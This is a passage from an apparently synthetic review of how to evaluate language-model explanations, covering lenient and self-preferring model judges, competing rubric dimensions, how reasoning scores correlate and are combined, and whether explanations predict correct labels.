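GPT-4o-mini's overall rate does not show how much its performance differed between dimensions. It approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the bad differential reasoning. These percentages are consistent with about 84 wrong diagnoses and 33 reasoning failures, of which it probably approved 13 and 32. To reject a wrong diagnosis, the judge only had to compare it with the correct one in its prompt, but it had no such reference for the reasoning.

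All four judges are small or old, and stronger models would presumably do better. The test also contains only failures, so it cannot measure how often a judge rejects good reasoning, and a judge that rejected everything would score perfectly. Still, the difference between dimensions shows the risk of validating a judge on only one. An evaluator who validated GPT-4o-mini on diagnoses alone would have trusted it to judge reasoning too.

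Converting scores to a human scale, as Rulers does, would not solve this problem. Conversion can correct a judge that consistently scores half a point too high, but it cannot separate good reasoning from bad if the judge gives both the same score.

Ajmal and colleagues also report that both diagnosing models favoured their own answers when acting as judges. HuatuoGPT-o1 gave its own answers an average score of 0.882, while the other judges gave them 0.786. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 0.907 and 0.856. The evidence for self-preference is weaker than these gaps suggest, especially for HuatuoGPT-o1, which approved every failure it scored and may overrate all models' answers. To distinguish self-preference from general leniency, the researchers would need to compare how much each judge overrates its own answers with how much it overrates other models' answers. Choosing a judge from a different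 family than the model under test is still prudent.

Model judges often score generously. For example, human raters were stricter than a GPT-4 judge on Ochieng and colleagues' sentiment explanations. When a model judge gives a system high marks, it is worth checking how often that judge gives low ones.

### What to automate

The safest division of labour follows from how much interpretation each check requires:

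| Dimension | Program | Model judge, with human checks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Do the cited words and numbers appear in the input? | Does the evidence bear on the label? | Does the conclusion follow, and what did the rationale leave out? |
| Input faithfulness | Do the stated values match the record? | Does the input support each claim? | Are the unstated assumptions reasonable? |
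| Causal faithfulness | Does the label change when the cited evidence changes? | Which evidence does the rationale cite? | Are the altered inputs realistic? |
| Structural compliance | Are the required parts present and in order? | Does each part do its job? | Is a departure from the format justified? |
| Taxonomy alignment | Is the category on the list? | Does the rationale apply the written definition? | Is the category contested, or the reference wrong? |

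Evaluators should use a program for any check it can do, even one that looks easy for a model. In *RubricEval* (2026), all four judges had trouble checking format, and GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time about whether items were in the required order. A few lines of code could check the order of three headings without error.

If a team has many human scores for a stable task, a small model trained on them may do better than a general judge. On a set of graded chemistry answers described in *Autorubric*, a small trained model matched human graders on 86.8% of criteria, while Gemini 3 Flash, with five examples in its prompt, matched them on 80.7%.

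People still need to write the rubric, decide contested cases and check the judge. The checks have to include explanations the judge approved, because reading only the rejected ones would miss any unsound reasoning that a lenient judge accepted. Suppose a judge approves 900 of 1,000 explanations, and reviewers read 100 of the approved ones and find 8 with unsound reasoning. That suggests about 72 unsound explanations among the 900, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 135.

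## Whether the dimensions are distinct and how to combine them

Reviewers, programs or model judges give each explanation four scores, one for each dimension. Whether it makes sense to combine the scores depends on how far they measure different things. The choice of these four dimensions is also debatable, since other researchers have picked quite different criteria.

### Other sets of criteria

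In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) score reasoning for factuality, coherence, utility and faithfulness. They take the first three from a taxonomy by Lee and Hockenmaier but replace its fourth category, validity, with "faithfulness", by which they mean internal consistency, with no contradictions or unjustified leaps.

This is a third meaning of "faithfulness", besides input faithfulness and causal faithfulness. The explanation that blamed thousands of forged addresses for the UDP flood doesn't contradict itself, so it could score well in this sense. Zhou and colleagues' reviewers would mark it down for faithfulness because the addresses were made up, while Pathak and colleagues' judge would penalise the same error under factuality.

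*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) presents a rubric for explanations on any subject that separates the parts an explanation needs from the qualities that make it good. A commentary, the simplest type of explanation, needs an action (such as choosing an answer) and a reason. A justification adds evidence, and an argument adds emotional appeals and qualifiers. The eight qualities are grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence, plausibility and a clear stance.

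Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, measure how a model behaves over repeated runs instead of rating single explanations:

- Correctness is the share of right answers.
- Consistency is how often three runs give the same answer.
- Robustness is how often a right answer survives rewording of the question.
- Logical coherence is the share of neighbouring sentences that do not contradict each other, according to an inference model.
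- Efficiency combines correctness with brevity.
- Stability is how similar the reasoning is in meaning across three runs.

The criteria match only loosely:

| Four-part rubric | Pathak and colleagues | Galvan-Sosa and colleagues | Şenol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Factuality, in part | Evidence | None |
| Input faithfulness | Factuality | None | None |
| Structural compliance | Coherence, in part | Required parts | None |
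| Taxonomy alignment | None | None | None |
| No counterpart in the rubric | Internal consistency, utility | Conciseness, plausibility, quality of language | All six |

The other sets have no counterpart to taxonomy alignment because they are for general use, where there may be no categories to apply. The most serious gap in the four-part rubric is logical validity, or whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Taxonomy alignment covers this only for the choice of category.

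None of the four sets has a criterion for completeness, so an explanation can omit the evidence against its label without scoring lower. Calibrated confidence is also missing; Zhou and colleagues announced it but did not report it. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' evaluators check whether an argument contains qualifiers, but not whether the stated doubt matches how often the model is wrong.

None of the four includes causal faithfulness either. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity, which concerns the internal workings of AI models, because they considered it too specific for a general rubric. That choice is defensible, since Jiang and colleagues argue that measuring it takes a separate intervention.

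### How closely the scores move together

Pathak and colleagues had nine open models answer questions from six benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to graduate-level science. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the first three had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other, where 1 means identical rankings. Factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61.

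The three closely related scores are almost interchangeable for ranking models. The ranking by faithfulness alone had a correlation of 0.994 with the ranking by all four dimensions, compared with 0.861 for factuality alone.

The dimensions may be less interchangeable for judging a particular explanation. These correlations are between averages, which tend to correlate more strongly than individual scores because a weak model on a hard benchmark scores badly on every dimension. Two dimensions could correlate at 0.95 across the 54 averages and still differ on many individual explanations.

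The dimensions may correlate highly because they reflect one underlying quality, since a model that understands a problem will probably take valid, useful steps in a sensible order. The criteria may also overlap. Pathak and colleagues instruct the judge to take points off faithfulness for unjustified leaps and off coherence for missing connecting logic, so a single gap in an argument can lower both scores.

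Another possibility is rubric interference, in which a rater's general impression affects every score. GPT-4o-mini gave all four scores in one pass and could see the correct answer. If it lowered all four scores whenever the final answer was wrong, the scores would correlate even if the underlying qualities did not.

Pathak and colleagues' human ratings don't rule this out. Ten annotators scored 500 pieces of reasoning, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.73. But each piece got all four scores from a single annotator who, like the judge, could see the correct answer, so the same general impression could have affected both sets of scores.

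Scoring each dimension separately, as *Autorubric* does, should limit the problem. In *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, specialised judges came closer to experts' scores than a single judge that gave all the scores together. On a four-point scale, the average error for grounding was 0.19 with the specialised judges and 0.24 with the single judge. But the single judge was a very small model chosen for speed, so separating the scores may not explain the whole difference.

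Planted errors allow a more direct test. If an evaluator changes only the packet rate that an explanation cites, its faithfulness score should fall and its structural compliance score should stay the same. If both fall, the rater's general impression is probably affecting the scores. Zhou and colleagues' four scores should be tested this way because they rose so evenly.

#### Low correlations and scoring errors

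Low correlations need checking too. In an early version of their paper, Şenol and colleagues reported that 11 of the 15 pairs of dimensions correlated below 0.5, and took this as evidence that the dimensions were largely independent. In the current version, after they corrected two scoring errors, only 6 pairs correlate below 0.5.

The program had two errors. When checking answers, it accepted a short answer that appeared anywhere in the response, so the "d" in "drastic" could count as choosing option D. When measuring consistency, it compared whole responses, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as inconsistent.

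The early version gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a correctness of 0.872 and a consistency of 0.417. Simple arithmetic could have shown that these figures conflict. If a model is right 87% of the time, two independent runs should agree on at least 0.87² ≈ 76% of questions, because two right answers to the same question match. The corrected figures are 0.783 for correctness and 0.781 for consistency, and the two measures now correlate at 0.928 across models and datasets.

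Some of the other links between dimensions result from how the scores are calculated. Efficiency is zero for any wrong answer, so it is almost certain to rise and fall with correctness, and the two correlate at 0.917. Robustness counts only questions that the model originally got right.

Logical coherence is the exception. It accounts for five of the six weakly correlated pairs, and its correlation with correctness is −0.08. Şenol and colleagues conclude that it adds information that correctness lacks. It may, but the low correlation alone doesn't show this, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

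This score may not measure good reasoning. Phi-2, a small model, had the highest logical coherence of the seven models tested (0.860) and the lowest correctness (0.426). A one-sentence response gets a perfect 1 because it has no second sentence to contradict. The researchers acknowledge that a high score means only that the program detected no local contradiction. They would need to compare the score with expert ratings of the same responses to establish that it measures good reasoning.

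### Ways to combine the scores

The rule for combining scores can decide which model wins. Here are invented averages for two models on the four-part rubric, using a scale from 0 to 2:

| | Evidence grounding | Faithfulness | Structural compliance | Taxonomy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Model B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Model A writes orderly explanations that cite real features and use the right categories, but also adds claims that the record doesn't support. Model B's explanations are less polished but contain fewer unsupported claims.

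| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.70 | 1.60 | A |
| Weighted average, with faithfulness counting for half | 1.47 | 1.63 | B |
| Minimum of 1.5 on every dimension | Fail | Pass | B |
| Average, capped at the faithfulness score | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |
| Profile of all four scores | No total | No total | Depends on the use |

#### Averages and weights

In a plain average, a high score for structure can offset invented claims. HateXScore's unweighted average has the same weakness. Equal weights also favor whatever overlapping dimensions have in common. In Pathak and colleagues' score, three closely correlated dimensions provide three-quarters of the total, so factuality has little influence.

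Their formula converts each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the average. An orderly, consistent argument built on a fabricated premise might get 5 for faithfulness, coherence and utility and 1 for factuality, for a total of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. Some of Phi-4-Reasoning's real outputs solved the problem correctly and then repeated themselves at length. They earned 5 for factuality and 2 for the other three dimensions, or about 0.44. A security team would probably prefer the repetitive explanation, but the fabricated one scores much higher.

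Weights can correct for this if the evaluator has a reason for them. Şenol and colleagues tried seven sets of weights, for uses such as medical triage and legal compliance. The early version of the paper reported substantial changes in the ranking. After the corrections, six of the seven sets produce the same ranking of all seven models.

Only the weights for small devices, which give efficiency half of the total, change the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash then passes DeepSeek-V3 by 0.662 to 0.657, and Phi-2 passes Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.460 to 0.459. These margins are too small to base a choice on. The weights have little effect because most of the dimensions correlate with correctness, so a model that leads on one usually leads on the others. Where models have different strengths, as in the invented pair, an evaluator who sets the weights after seeing the scores can choose which model ranks first.

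#### Minimum thresholds

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues use yes-or-no thresholds in a fixed order. If an explanation lacks an action or a reason, the evaluation ends. Otherwise, it has to pass six checks on language and content to count as a good commentary. The evaluator looks for evidence and judges whether it is plausible only after the explanation passes these checks.

This prevents strengths from hiding a failure, but the order of the checks matters a lot. An explanation that fails on conciseness is a "bad commentary", and its evidence is never assessed. That could happen often, since Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found that wordiness was the main reason for low ratings of models' explanations. A wordy explanation with excellent evidence would get the same result as an incoherent one. For attack detection, it would be better to check the evidence first.

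#### Caps

Kuaishou's rubric combines an overall score with thresholds on the most important dimensions. The company asks viewers why they like or dislike a livestream, and trained a model to write such reasons for streamers who have few or no responses. Judges score each reason from 1 to 4 on coherence, relevance, specificity, safety, grounding and whether it matches the requested opinion (a like or a dislike).

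Relevance, safety, grounding and the match with the requested opinion are hard dimensions, which means that if any of them scores 2 or less, the overall score cannot exceed 2, which is below acceptable quality. For example, a reason that scores 4 on five dimensions and 1 on grounding averages 3.5, but its overall score is at most 2.

A final model, the senior reviewer, applies the cap and assigns the overall score. In *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation*, adding this reviewer to the specialised judges cut the average error against experts' overall scores from 0.29 to 0.20. Experts differed from each other by 0.12. The experts used the same rubric, and the reviewer had learned from their scores, so the smaller error is evidence that the reviewer applies the rule as experts do, but not that the rule is right.

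Caps and thresholds also increase the effect of a judge's individual mistakes on the final score. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a good explanation on each of four hard dimensions 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it will cap 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the good explanations. Keeping the list of hard dimensions short reduces this risk, as does having a person review the failures.

For the traffic task, input faithfulness is the obvious hard dimension. Taxonomy alignment should be another if the team chooses its response by attack type. Structure should not be one, since an analyst can still use a sound explanation in the wrong format. The evaluator should apply the rule to each explanation, not to the averages. A good report would give the share that passes alongside the four-score profile, so that readers with other priorities can judge for themselves.

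### Choosing which explanations to score

A model can answer the same question many times with different reasoning, so an evaluator also has to decide which answers to include. The Filtered Reasoning Score includes only the answers the model is most confident about. Pathak and colleagues argue that these matter most because many systems generate several answers and use the one with the highest confidence.

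For each benchmark, a model answers every question 16 times. The evaluator measures the model's confidence in an answer by averaging the probabilities it gave to the least probable 10% of the answer's tokens. The evaluator then pools all the answers, keeps the most confident 10%, and averages the judge's reasoning scores for 50 of them.

On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were both 63.6% accurate, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100. Across all six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B ranked first of nine models on accuracy but seventh on the filtered score. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ranked eighth on accuracy and second on the filtered score.

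Reasoning quality explains less of those two changes in rank than it seems to, because the accuracy ranking uses one standard answer per question, while the filtered score uses only confident answers. The small DeepSeek model's accuracy was 70.2% on the most confident 10% of answers, compared with 42.9% on standard answers. It would already be third, and Qwen2.5-7B sixth, if the models were ranked by accuracy on confident answers.

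Phi-4-Reasoning is a better example of what the reasoning scores add. It had the highest accuracy on confident answers (79.3%) but ranked sixth on the filtered score. Repetition made its reasoning worse but also made its text easy to predict, which raised its measured confidence.

The filtered score also generalizes to new material to some extent. A model's average score on five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.71 with its score on the sixth, which fell to 0.50 without the two closely related DeepSeek models.

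### What reasoning scores predict

A useful reasoning score should be related to correctness without simply repeating it. If the two are related, the score might help an evaluator find wrong labels when there is no reference to check against. But a score that predicted correctness perfectly would give full marks to correct labels reached by poor reasoning, and detecting those is a main reason to score reasoning. Measuring the relationship requires raters who do not know the correct label, so Pathak and colleagues' scores cannot be used for this.

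In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell from a model's short explanation if the model's label was correct. Four models produced 30,300 labels with explanations for what teachers said in mathematics lessons, using categories such as restating a pupil's words or pressing for reasoning. The researchers trained the classifier on the words in the explanations and tested it on lessons left out of the training data. Its F1 for identifying correct labels was 0.83.

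That is less impressive than it sounds. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 54% of the labels were correct, so a program that called every label correct would have an F1 of about 0.70. Still, the classifier could help decide which labels people should check. Out of 100 labels, it would accept about 57, and 46 of those (81%) would be correct, compared with 54% of all labels.

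Some of this success may have little to do with reasoning, because the words in an explanation reveal which category the model chose, and models are more accurate on some categories than others. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each category, F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning. A program given only the chosen category and the name of the model would be a useful baseline.

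The researchers also found that explanations for incorrect labels contained more hedging and were usually longer than those for correct labels. Explanations for correct labels had more causal words such as "because", but only 0.18 per 100 words, compared with 0.12 for incorrect labels. Such words are too rare to help judge a single short explanation.

Hedging words can also mislead. Explaining an incorrect label, one model wrote that the teacher was clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues treat "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the model was describing what the teacher said about a floating object.

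Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked at which evidence an explanation mentions. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Patil trained simple classifiers on the same tasks to find the words in each text that most strongly supported or contradicted a label, then counted how many of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the results with up to five words of each kind and logistic regression as the simple classifier:

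| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | Correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Short descriptions | Wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News | Correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News | Wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | Wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

The pattern is consistent, but the method may have produced part of it. According to the description of the experiments, a word counts as supporting if it favours the simple classifier's label, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the simple classifier correctly calls a review positive, while DeepSeek-R1 calls it negative and quotes "dull". "Dull" supports DeepSeek-R1's label but would count as contradicting evidence. Such disagreements will be more common when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, so the asymmetry could appear even if DeepSeek-R1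 always cited words that fit its own label.

Defining support by DeepSeek-R1's label would remove this problem, but the difficulty of the texts would still matter. A review with mixed evidence is easier to mislabel and harder to explain without mentioning words that support the opposite label. Patil also compares only averages, which don't show how well the measure would identify individual errors. DeepSeek-R1 mislabelled just 3.5% of the film reviews, so even a fairly accurate warning would mostly flag correct labels.

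Neither Patil nor Ahtisham and colleagues used rubric scores, so their results don't establish whether evidence grounding or input faithfulness predicts a correct label.
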